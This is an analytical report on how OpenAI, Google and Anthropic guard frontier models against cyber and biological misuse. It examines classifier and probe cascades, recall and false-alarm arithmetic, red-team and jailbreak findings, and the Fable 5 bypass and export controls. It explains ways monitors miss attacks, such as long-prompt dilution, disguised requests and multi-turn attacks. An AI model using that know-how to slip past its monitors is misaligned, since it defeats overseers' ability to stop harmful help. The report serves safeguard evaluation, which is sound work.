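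Later system cards give limited new information about these monitors. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reused ChatGPT agent's biology monitors and repeated their figures without new tests. OpenAI treated both products as potentially dangerous in chemistry too, but the published monitor figures cover only biology. In March 2026, OpenAI described the same two cybersecurity stages for GPT-5.4 Thinking but gave no recall figures for either.

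For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI evaluated the two stages together on borderline cases from real traffic, conversations its investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples. It says the reasoning monitor performed comparably to GPT-5.5's. Testing the stages together is a better method because it avoids combining results from two unrelated test sets.

### How many false alarms these figures imply

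The 2025 biology figures and the GPT-5.3-Codex figures include precision but no false-positive rate. Precision does give the number of false alarms for a given number of correct flags. For every 100 items in the test set that the monitor should have flagged:

- The biology monitor caught about 84 and wrongly flagged about 46 others.
- The cybersecurity monitor caught about 78 prompts and wrongly flagged about 132 others.
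- It caught about 89 answers and wrongly flagged about 280 others.

Calculating false-positive rates from these figures would require the number of allowed items in each test. If the biology test had 100 allowed items for every 100 forbidden ones, 46 false alarms would be a rate of 46%, but with 1,000 allowed items the rate would be 4.6%.

The cybersecurity monitor's precision looks much worse, perhaps partly because attackers and defenders use the same techniques. But the difference may also reflect a larger share of allowed items in the test. OpenAI still lists limited precision among the remaining risks, because reviewers who have to work through many false alarms may be slow to find a malicious user.

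### Multiplying the two recalls

The cascade catches a harmful message only if the topic classifier passes it on and the reasoning monitor then flags it. If the two stages' mistakes are independent, the combined recall is the product of their recalls:

- Biology: 0.960 × 0.838 = 0.804, or about 80%
- Cybersecurity prompts: 0.90 × 0.778 = 0.700, or about 70%
- Cybersecurity answers: 0.90 × 0.888 = 0.799, or about 80%

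The cybersecurity results are slightly low, because 90% is the minimum recall of the first stage.

Whether the two stages' errors are independent has little effect on the combined recall for biology. The topic classifier misses 4% of messages. The combined recall is 83.8% if the reasoning monitor would also have missed all of those, and 79.8% if it would have caught them all.

The assumption that the topic classifier's 96% figure applies to harmful messages is much shakier. OpenAI measured it on biology content in normal traffic, nearly all of which is presumably innocent and undisguised. If the topic classifier recognised only 70% of disguised harmful messages, combined recall would fall to about 59%. The reasoning monitor's figure, by contrast, is probably too low, since its test was deliberately difficult and plainly worded requests should be easier to catch. The 80% figure therefore helps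 show how the stages interact, but it is a poor estimate of recall in the live service.

The cascade also has two chances to catch a harmful exchange, because it checks both the prompt and the answer. With recalls of 70% on prompts and 80% on answers, it would catch 94% of harmful exchanges if the two checks were independent. If the answer check would catch everything the prompt check does, the figure would stay at 80%. The actual figure is probably in between, since a disguise in the prompt will often carry over into the answer.

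### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched all seven. The institute's testers could read the policy and the monitor's reasoning, which ordinary attackers can't. FAR.AI spent 40 hours on the same product and found three weaknesses, none of which defeated every layer. It then spent 80 hours on GPT-5 and, according to OpenAI, found one possible way past the whole monitoring system, but the answers obtained that way were substantially worse.

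Participants on a platform run by Gray Swan, a security company, also tried to jailbreak GPT-5. They submitted 277 jailbreak reports from 28,367 attempts. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and found that the monitor would have blocked 58, while the other two were grading errors. This is much better than the monitor's 83.8% recall, probably because the recall test included attacks chosen for having beaten an earlier monitor.

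*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, calls the combination of refusal training and monitoring moderately robust and warns that sophisticated users may do better than the test figures suggest. The cybersecurity results support that warning. Red teamers working for OpenAI spent 1,375 hours attacking the cybersecurity monitor and found six jailbreaks that worked on all six test requests, or one for every 229 hours of work. The UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. With up to 200 tries per request, it succeeded on 77.8% of a set of forbidden requests. (The monitor's recall on prompts happens to be the same number, but the two are unrelated.)

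In a separate campaign, OpenAI's red teamers looked for forbidden content that the monitor failed to recognise. They reported 279 misses, of which experts confirmed 132. We can't calculate recall because OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts the monitor caught. OpenAI concluded that the monitor needed more hardening but released the model, citing its other safeguards.

The results for GPT-6 Astra are better. Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, which cover both how much forbidden content an attack unlocks and how much it weakens the model. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added protections against them.

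SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused more harmless requests, 4.7% compared with 1%. These figures include the model's own refusals, so the monitor may not be responsible for either change.

### What happens after a flag

ChatGPT agent blocks content that the reasoning monitor flags. OpenAI also scans conversations for signs that someone is trying to make a biological weapon, and human experts help decide whether to ban the account. In extreme cases, the company may notify the police. OpenAI tested this process on two days of red-teaming traffic. It put every active red teamer in the queue for human review, and staff banned all of their accounts.

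Account review makes imperfect recall less of a problem. If the cascade misses 20% of harmful messages and its misses are independent, the chance of missing five in a row is about 3 in 10,000. OpenAI expects that someone making a biological weapon would need to question the model for weeks or months, which would give the cascade many chances to flag them. A universal jailbreak undermines this reasoning, because the misses would no longer be independent.

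Enforcement is harder when a customer builds a product on OpenAI's models, because thousands of people may share that customer's account. For GPT-5, OpenAI introduced an identifier that lets developers distinguish their end users. OpenAI may hold a flagged user's answers until the monitor has checked them, or ban that user without blocking the whole product.

Cybersecurity flags had a milder effect at first. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the system sent high-risk GPT-5.3-Codex traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at hacking. With GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI dropped this practice and began blocking individual messages for customers whose data it had agreed not to keep, unless they had trusted access. For other customers, it relied on monitoring and later action against accounts. Even a monitor with perfect recall wouldn't stop the first harmful answer for them, because it only helps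 OpenAI find the user afterwards.

GPT-6 Astra has a faster intervention for higher-risk uses. If the activation classifiers detect that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the answer, runs a second check, and then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. OpenAI can also apply stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex because it expected the monitor to flag valuable defensive work. People who frequently did high-risk dual-use work had to verify their identity to keep access to the model's advanced capabilities. The programme covers work such as taking malware apart to see how it works and penetration testing, in which security staff try to break into a system with its owner's permission. Members who repeatedly seek help with harmful actions can still lose access.

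Defenders continued to complain, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many faced high refusal rates across the leading AI models. In August 2026 OpenAI expanded trusted access through Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders, and divided it into two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* explains that Daybreak Blue removes the guards that screen cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and to do specialised security work.

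Daybreak Blue's effect depends heavily on the task. According to OpenAI, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate from 5% to 90% on writing code that proves a vulnerability is exploitable, and from 8% to 66% on simulated attacks for testing defences. If Blue changes only the guards, then the guards had been blocking most of this work, and the model itself usually did not refuse it.

For more advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together, the model's own refusals matter far more. The Next Web reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with its standard safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

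Trusted access for GPT-6 Astra gives members weaker guards than ordinary users face, but OpenAI says that it still monitors members and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help. Members must also turn on extra account security to use Daybreak Blue, since an attacker who took over a defender's account would face the same weaker guards.

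## Google's activation probes for cyberattack requests

Checking every request with a second language model can double the cost of running a chatbot if the two models are similarly capable. Google's researchers therefore tried the cheaper method that Anthropic used for weapons-related content, a probe that reads the protected model's activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then tested the probes on kinds of input that were rare in the training data or missing from it. One standard design missed 10% of cyberattack requests in short prompts and 88% in very long ones.

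### Training data and test sets

The small training set included 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 short harmless prompts, 41 conversations in which an attack develops over several turns, and an unstated number of harmless security questions. The team deliberately left out long prompts, which take much more compute to train on. Each probe reads one layer in the middle of Gemini and checks only the input, not Gemini's answer.

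The team tested the probes on several kinds of attack:

- Short attacks are single requests of under 10,000 tokens, which security specialists selected and labelled.
- Long attacks combine a harmful request with a very large amount of code from public software projects.
- Multi-turn attacks are synthetic conversations that begin innocently and become openly malicious.
- Known jailbreaks apply published techniques to the short attacks, giving 17,108 prompts.
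- Adaptive red teaming consists of 431 attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote in a less direct form. An automatic grader checked that they still drew harmful answers.

To measure false alarms, the team used 33,132 short coding requests and 812 long coding prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. It also used "hard negatives", which are harmless questions and conversations about security that look like attacks.

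Some of these sets are smaller than they first appear. One table lists 1,718 long attacks, but according to an appendix, only 436 remained after the team removed overlaps with the training data, and nearly all the published error rates are consistent with a set of 231. Every published rate for the multi-turn hard negatives is a multiple of 1/61, so that set probably had 61 conversations, in which case each one changes the rate by 1.6 percentage points.

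### How long prompts dilute a probe's score

Gemini produces a list of activations, x_j, for each token j of a prompt. The probe gives every token a score, then has to combine, or pool, all n scores into one number to compare with the threshold. The simplest way is to take the mean. With learned weights w, a linear probe with mean pooling calculates:

- f = (w·x_1 + w·x_2 + … + w·x_n) / n

Averaging scores over all tokens can miss a short attack in a long prompt. Suppose an attack takes up 100 tokens that score 8 each, and all other tokens score −1. In a 200-token prompt, the mean is 3.5, well above a threshold of 0. In a 900,000-token prompt, it is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with no attack.

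An attention probe reduces this problem by giving some tokens more weight than others. A small neural network first turns each x_j into a shorter list, y_j. Several "heads" then pool the tokens separately, and the probe adds up their results. In head h, v_h determines a token's score and q_h its weight:

- a_j = exp(q_h·y_j)
- f_h = (the sum over all j of a_j · (v_h·y_j)) / (the sum over all j of a_j)

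If each attack token in the example had 150 times the weight of an ordinary one, the attack would have 99% of the total weight in the short prompt but less than 2% in the long one. The long prompt's score would be about −0.85, still far below the threshold. Training on short prompts would do little to increase the difference in weight further, because a ratio of 150 is already enough for those prompts.

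In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the attention probe missed 87.9% of the long attacks and flagged none of the long harmless prompts. These results contradict their claim that attention probes raise too many alarms on long inputs.

### Pooling methods for long prompts

The team's first alternative, MultiMax, keeps only the highest-scoring token in each head:

- f = the sum over all h of (the highest v_h·y_j in the prompt)

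MultiMax takes the maximum over tokens, so harmless text can't dilute the signal from an attack, and it missed only 0.4% of long attacks. But each additional token is another chance for a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million triggered a flag, a 1,000-token prompt would have a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and a 900,000-token prompt would have a 59% chance. MultiMax flagged 7.8% of the long harmless prompts, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82.1%.

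An earlier method from Anthropic uses a running average, which a single odd token affects less:

- E_j = 0.5 · (w·x_j) + 0.5 · E_(j−1)
- f = the highest E_j in the prompt

This probe missed 1.7% of long attacks, but it flagged 13.6% of the long harmless prompts and 75.4% of the harmless security conversations. We can't infer from these results how Anthropic's 2026 probe would do, since that probe reads every layer and uses a different training loss.

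The design that Kramár and colleagues chose for further experiments combines attention with a maximum. It calculates an attention-weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens, and keeps the highest average:

- r_t = (the sum of a_j · (v·y_j) from j = t−9 to t) / (the sum of a_j from j = t−9 to t)
- f = the highest r_t in the prompt

The rolling-window probe averages scores over neighbouring tokens, so an attack's score depends on the text immediately around it and not on the length of the prompt. A single harmless token with a high score usually distorts the result less than in MultiMax, because its neighbours pull the average down. The probe missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts.

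The team also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to repeatedly modify programs and keeps the best ones. Starting from an attention probe, AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs and found pooling methods similar to MultiMax without being given them.

### Error rates on each test set

The table gives error rates in percent. For attacks, an error is a missed attack, so recall is 100 minus the figure shown. In the last column, Gemini 2.5 Flash is a text classifier prompted with instructions for detecting attacks.

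| Test set | Linear probe, mean | Attention probe | Attention probe trained on long prompts too | Rolling-window probe | AlphaEvolve probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 8.6 | 9.7 | 8.6 |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1 | 87.9 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.3 | 35.9 | 29.3 | 26.3 | 32.1 | 13.5 |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 11.3 | 8.7 |
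| Adaptive attacks missed | 47.6 | 43.4 | 35.5 | 42.5 | 27.6 | 20.7 |
| Short coding requests flagged | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Long coding prompts flagged | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Short security questions flagged | 11.4 | 10.1 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 14.1 |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 8.2 | 3.3 | 4.9 | 11.5 | 6.6 | 19.7 |

The team trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. The rolling-window and AlphaEvolve probes reliably beat the older designs on overall error, but the results don't show which of the two is better.

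The team set the thresholds by minimising a weighted average of the error rates on the validation data. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on hard negatives 2. The team had first given missed attacks a weight of 1. At that setting, the rolling-window design flagged only 0.2% of short coding requests but missed 69.6% of the adaptive attacks.

By the same weighted measure, the paper reports an overall test error of 2.64% for the rolling-window probe and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This doesn't fit the paper's statement elsewhere that its improved probes outperform language models. Its other description, "comparable", is fairer. The overall figures are also hard to reproduce. Applying the stated weights to the nine published rates for the rolling-window probe gives about 4.2%, so the separate rates are a safer guide.

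### What better pooling repaired

Better pooling fixed the problem with long prompts. The rolling-window probe missed 3.0% of long attacks, even though its training data had no long prompts. Adding long prompts to the attention probe's training data cut its miss rate from 87.9% to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive. The evidence from the AlphaEvolve probe is a little weaker because the search used some long prompts to decide which designs to keep.

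Pooling helped much less with conversations. The rolling-window probe still missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed. This may be because a ten-token window suits attacks contained in one passage, and the harm in these conversations becomes clear only over several turns. Gemini's activations carry information from earlier turns, but a probe may not learn to use it from only 41 such conversations in the training data.

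Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad coverage needs both better architecture and more varied training data. That seems likely, but their main comparison changes the training data for only one design, the attention probe, and only by adding long prompts. Every probe in it was trained on data that included the 41 conversations, so we can't tell how much those helped, or whether a few thousand more would close the gap.

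Every probe in the table also missed more than a quarter of the adaptive attacks. These were adaptive only in a limited sense, because the attacking model had one attempt at each request and got no feedback. When the team gave it feedback over ten rounds, it did no better than when it repeated the first round. Improving the attacker's instructions with AlphaEvolve raised its success rate per attempt from 20% to 26%. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

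### Later evidence on training data and pooling

A much larger experiment gives better evidence about training data. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for Beam, a model from their company, Reflection AI. They used more than a million labelled passages, mostly from long sessions in which AI agents used software tools. Their probe combines activations across tokens with a small recurrent network, which updates a summary of the session at every token. The study compares related designs but doesn't replicate Google's work, since the protected model, data and labels all differ.

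With 10,000 labelled passages, the recurrent probe did about as well as a simple one that scored each token separately. With more data, it became better than the simple probe at locating harmful passages, and it was still improving at a million labelled passages. The best architecture therefore seems to depend on the amount of training data, and Google's few thousand examples may have been too few to show how well some designs could perform.

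With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in the validation data, the recurrent probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages. With a limit of 1%, it caught 65.0%. A probe with the same kind of attention pooling as Google's caught 88.4% at the 5% limit and 43.4% at the 1% limit. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the language model that labelled the data left out passages it couldn't label consistently.

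Coverage was still uneven. At the 1% setting, the recurrent probe caught 92.1% of harmful sessions from the team's synthetic data but only 72.7% of those from deployment data. The format problem can also be the reverse of Google's. Alfano and colleagues trained mainly on long sessions, and their probe caught 78.7% of harmful isolated requests at the 5% setting. When few false alarms were acceptable, three general-purpose language models separated harmful from harmless isolated requests better than the probe did.

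Two other studies suggest caution about applying Google's results to other tasks. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) found that probes trained on synthetic data worked well on varied real-world text. Those probes detected conversations with potentially serious consequences, which may be easier than separating an attacker's request from a defender's. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes probes trained to reproduce another guard's verdicts on chatbot answers. For these probes, attention pooling did consistently worse than a plain mean, and in one test the gap was largest on long answers. An imbalance between harmful and harmless training examples was part of the cause, and correcting it narrowed the gap.

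### Pairing the probe with a language model

Kramár and colleagues also combined their probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade. Two thresholds, τ_1 and τ_2, divide the probe's scores into three ranges:

- At or below τ_1, the system lets the request through.
- Between τ_1 and τ_2, Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the request and decides.
- At or above τ_2, the system flags the request without a second check.

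Anthropic's cascade sends everything that scores above one threshold to a second classifier, while Google's sends only the uncertain cases. Google's works because the probe and Flash make different mistakes. Flash catches more multi-turn and adaptive attacks, while the probe wrongly flags fewer harmless security questions.

The probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model, so the cost of the cascade depends almost entirely on how many requests reach Flash. The paper reports that its best cascade costs about one-fiftieth as much as using Flash on everything and has a lower error rate than Flash alone. It gives the share of requests sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The 3% figure fits the reported cost better, since sending 8% of requests of average length would cost about one-twelfth as much as sending them all. The error bars are wide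 and overlap for most of the cascades, so the saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy.

In the second stage, the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro gave worse results than Flash at every level of cost. Eight other prompts for the language model reduced either missed attacks or false alarms only by increasing the other. As in Anthropic's cascade, the second stage can't catch an attack that the probe has let through. This matters most for indirectly worded requests, which the probe misses most often.

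The arithmetic also understates how much a probe slows a live service. Alfano and colleagues held back each token of the answer until their probe had scored it. With 64 simultaneous users, this reduced the system's output by 4.8% when the probe shared a graphics processor with the protected model, and by 0.6% when it had its own. Even the larger reduction is small compared with the reduction from running a second language model on every request.

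### Deployment in Gemini

Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed Google's deployment of probes against cyber misuse in its Gemini products, but they don't report the deployed guard's recall or false-positive rate. On its own, the rolling-window probe would wrongly flag about 7,000 of every million harmless coding requests at the published threshold, which is probably too many for a guard that blocks answers outright.

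Google's later *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) evaluates coverage and resistance to jailbreaks separately, with a section on cybersecurity under each. The probe study gives a good reason for separating them, since a guard can miss an attack in a long prompt even if the user isn't trying to evade detection.

Google's approach for security professionals resembles OpenAI's trusted access. It released Gemini 4 Argon first to vetted defenders through its Fairwind Program (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). They received the model without its cybersecurity guardrails, while developers, businesses and consumers had to wait (Zorz, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*). Vetting identifies defenders in advance, so a guard doesn't have to identify them from their prompts alone.

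## Claude Fable 5 and its cybersecurity classifiers

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted organisations that defend important software, and it came without cybersecurity guards. Claude Fable 5 was released to everyone, with guards that hand flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Three days later the US government restricted both models because researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable's guards. Fable returned on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block that method.

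### What Anthropic launched

Fable's new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting Claude's answers to train a rival model). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for both models, adds a fourth area, the development of frontier AI models. In Anthropic's apps, users see a notice when Opus 4.8 has taken over. Developers who build products on Fable get a refusal by default and have to set up the switch to Opus themselves.

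The cybersecurity guard is a cascade of a linear probe and a text classifier, like the one Anthropic built for weapons-related requests. For training data, Anthropic started with forbidden cybersecurity exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, and added attacks from its automated red-teamers. It favoured long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse.

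Anthropic said at launch that the guards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure combines all areas, so it doesn't show how often the cybersecurity guard triggered. It suggests that the system is much stricter than Anthropic's weapons guard, which flagged 0.05% of traffic in its December 2025 trial, although the 5% figure counts sessions, which can each contain many exchanges.

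How much a flagged user loses depends on the task. The system card gives results for both models without guards:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a known vulnerability from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| Finding a memory error in open-source software without hints | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| Writing a working exploit for Firefox's JavaScript engine | 88.4% | 8.8% |

Switching to Opus 4.8 therefore removes most of the model's ability to write this kind of exploit, but much less of its ability to find flaws. This suits defenders fairly well, since they can fix many flaws without writing an exploit. In practice they may lose more than the table shows, because Opus 4.8 has its own, weaker cybersecurity guards.

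### Testing before the release

In one test, Anthropic gave the model 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser and told it to build exploits. Fable's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs (99.3%). Nobody tried to disguise the task, so the result is evidence that the classifiers detect undisguised attack work, but it is little evidence of how well they stop jailbreaks.

The test also counted whole runs instead of single requests. The guards took an average of 27 turns to flag a run, and a run could last up to 300 turns. If every turn had the same independent chance of being flagged, that chance would be only about 4%. The real chance was probably lower at the start, when the model may just be reading code, and higher once it began building an exploit. A guard can therefore catch nearly every long attack even if it misses many of the individual steps.

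Anthropic's launch announcement mentions a bug bounty that produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. According to the system card, most of that testing was on Opus 4.8 with very similar guards, not on Fable. Participants made about 100,000 attempts on Opus 4.8, which Anthropic thinks took around 1,000 hours, and found two jailbreaks, each limited to one of the simpler tasks. A private contest on Fable itself received 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. Participants couldn't automate their attacks through Anthropic's programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block, so the bounty was harder in some ways than a real attack.

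Specialist testers at the UK AI Security Institute got further. In a few hours, they found a jailbreak that got Fable to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably complete a long one. These results were interim, and the institute warned against comparing Fable with other models by how long the testers took.

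Trajectory Labs, a private testing company, tested the version of Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable's. It found a way to exploit a Firefox vulnerability and completed several simpler tasks, but no single strategy worked for all of them. Adapting the Firefox attack from an earlier version of the safeguards took five days. Another company, 10a Labs, spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware written and failed.

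Anthropic also built an automated attacker that could work for up to 400 turns and rewind whenever the guards blocked it. It completed 73% of a set of short tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. This is probably the best evidence that the new guards are an improvement, because the same attacker tried the same tasks on each model. But the comparison covers whole systems, so some of the difference may come from Fable's own refusals.

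One unnamed partner reported that Fable answered none of its single harmful requests, even when the partner applied 30 public jailbreak techniques. The UK institute got Fable to answer single requests within hours, so the partner's result shows only that those public techniques no longer worked.

### The Amazon report and the export controls

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the government barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic says it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

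Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor and former adviser to two US administrations, thinks the government wanted to block everyone, Americans included, and used export controls as the legal tool (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*).

Anthropic mainly argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. This is strong evidence that the reported outputs did little harm, but weaker evidence that the classifiers are robust, because a technique that gets an easy task past them may also work on a harder one. Anthropic says, however, that the technique allowed only one borderline kind of behaviour.

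On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

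By then Anthropic had trained the new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the model may give information that Anthropic considers too limited to help an attacker. Anthropic also acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it doesn't give the size of the increase in its announcement.

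### Why blocking 99% of one technique isn't 99% recall

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix as a single filter tuned to one technique. The 99% figure therefore measures only a small part of cybersecurity recall, which also covers requests for malware, ransomware and network intrusion in any wording.

Suppose attackers use 20 techniques equally often. Before the fix, the guards catch 80% of attacks that use 19 of them and none that use the 20th, so overall recall is 76%. Raising the detection rate for the 20th technique to 99% brings overall recall to about 81%. That gain would shrink as attackers moved to the other 19 techniques.

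A classifier trained to block a particular technique should do especially well on that technique, as Fomin's probes did on familiar datasets. A fair test of whether Anthropic's fix generalises would use bypasses its developers hadn't seen.

The figure should also be reported with a false-positive rate, because a classifier could block a technique 99% of the time either by learning exactly what makes it harmful or by blocking most requests that resemble it. The extra flags in routine coding suggest that Anthropic's new classifier blocks at least some requests because of such a resemblance.

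### Defenders and attackers send the same requests

Cybersecurity is harder for classifiers to cover than chemical weapons because many more people have good reasons to ask for the dangerous material. Hardly anyone has a legitimate need for help making a nerve agent, so a classifier can block all such help, and the main task is distinguishing it from ordinary chemistry. In cybersecurity, a company's own security staff look for the same flaws as criminals do, and may write the same exploit to prove that a flaw is serious. The staff have the system owner's permission, but a classifier usually can't verify that from the text.

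Cybersecurity requests also come up in ordinary programming. A developer who asks an AI model to review a program for bugs may be asking it to find vulnerabilities without thinking of it that way. Attackers can make money from a successful break-in, so Anthropic expects many of them to work hard to get past its safeguards.

When Fable returned, Anthropic published the four categories it uses to train the cybersecurity classifiers:

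| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, moving from one compromised computer to others | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find | Allow in principle, but block a large share as a precaution |
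| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, investigating a break-in | Allow |

Some activities in the prohibited category also have legitimate uses. Anthropic notes that defenders regularly practise evading security software and copying data out of a network to check whether their own systems would detect it. Anthropic prohibits both activities because they can do a lot of harm and are common in real attacks.

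Companies also set different policies for the same cybersecurity work. Anthropic counts reverse-engineering malware as benign, while OpenAI includes it in the work for which it set up vetted access. If both companies' classifiers flagged such a request, the flag would be an error under Anthropic's policy but could be correct under OpenAI's. Comparing the two companies' recall or false-positive rates for "cybersecurity" therefore requires matching their policies first.

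The hardest rule to apply may be the one for finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic wants Fable to find flaws that other widely available models could find, and to withhold those that only Fable or a top expert could. But two users can send the same request to check a program, and one program may have an obvious flaw while the other has a very subtle one. An input classifier would have to estimate how hard the flaw is to find before anyone has found it. A classifier that also reads the answer has more information, but it still has to estimate what other widely available models can do. Their abilities keep changing, so correct training labels can become wrong within months.

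The cybersecurity classifiers aren't meant to catch fraud and scams that don't involve malware, theft from cryptocurrency wallets, or software that gets past tests that check whether a user is human. Anthropic says that separate classifiers block some of these activities and that it doesn't consider others harmful. The gap is deliberate, like the one in Anthropic's chemical-weapons guard.

### The safety margin

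Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this band of requests the safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It did this by lowering the score threshold for blocking, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

A margin improves recall on borderline requests, and it also limits which requests a partly successful jailbreak can get through. Suppose a guard scores requests from 0 to 100 by how dangerous they look, and a disguise lowers every score by 30 points. With a threshold of 60, any disguised request that originally scored below 90 would get through, including serious attack work. With a threshold of 25, only those that originally scored below 55 would get through, and the attacker would gain very little if these were all harmless or low-risk.

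This protection works only if the disguise lowers the score by a limited amount. If the disguise makes a request for ransomware look like a request to sort a spreadsheet, the score may fall to 5, and no practical threshold would catch the request. Anthropic similarly distinguishes between minor jailbreaks, which get only into the safety margin or slightly beyond it, narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one specific harmful behaviour, and universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of them.

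Anthropic classes every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June as minor. This fits the published categories for most of what the Amazon researchers found, since finding flaws that other models can find is low-risk dual use. The exploit demonstration is harder to place, because writing exploits is high-risk dual use and Anthropic says it blocks Fable from generating them automatically. Its case for calling the bypass minor depends on how easy that particular exploit was, which is a judgement about harm. Judged by task type alone, the guard let through something it was supposed to stop.

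The margin also makes "false positive" ambiguous. A security analyst whose harmless network scan is blocked would call that a mistake, but Anthropic might say the classifier did what it was set to do. Unless the company keeps its definition fixed, a fall in its false-positive rate could mean either that the classifier has improved or that the company now counts more of its blocking as intentional.

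### Disagreement about the cost

Anthropic argues that the wide margin let it release the model's other abilities to everyone sooner. Its announcement says that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The announcement gives no detection rates with this verdict. Because the verdict also covers the original safeguards, which Amazon's researchers got past, it doesn't show how much the new classifier improved them.

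As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. It also said it would report significant jailbreaks quickly and share its fixes so that officials could test them independently. If the government publishes the test results, outsiders could eventually have better evidence than one favourable phrase.

Security professionals objected to two separate things. The first was the export order. Dozens of experts and executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift it, because they feared it would slow the people who find and fix flaws before criminals use them. Stokel-Walker gives the example of Mozilla, which used an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to identify 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser and then fixed them. But Mozilla had access to a restricted model, so its experience is better evidence for giving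 trusted defenders strong tools than for removing the safeguards for everyone.

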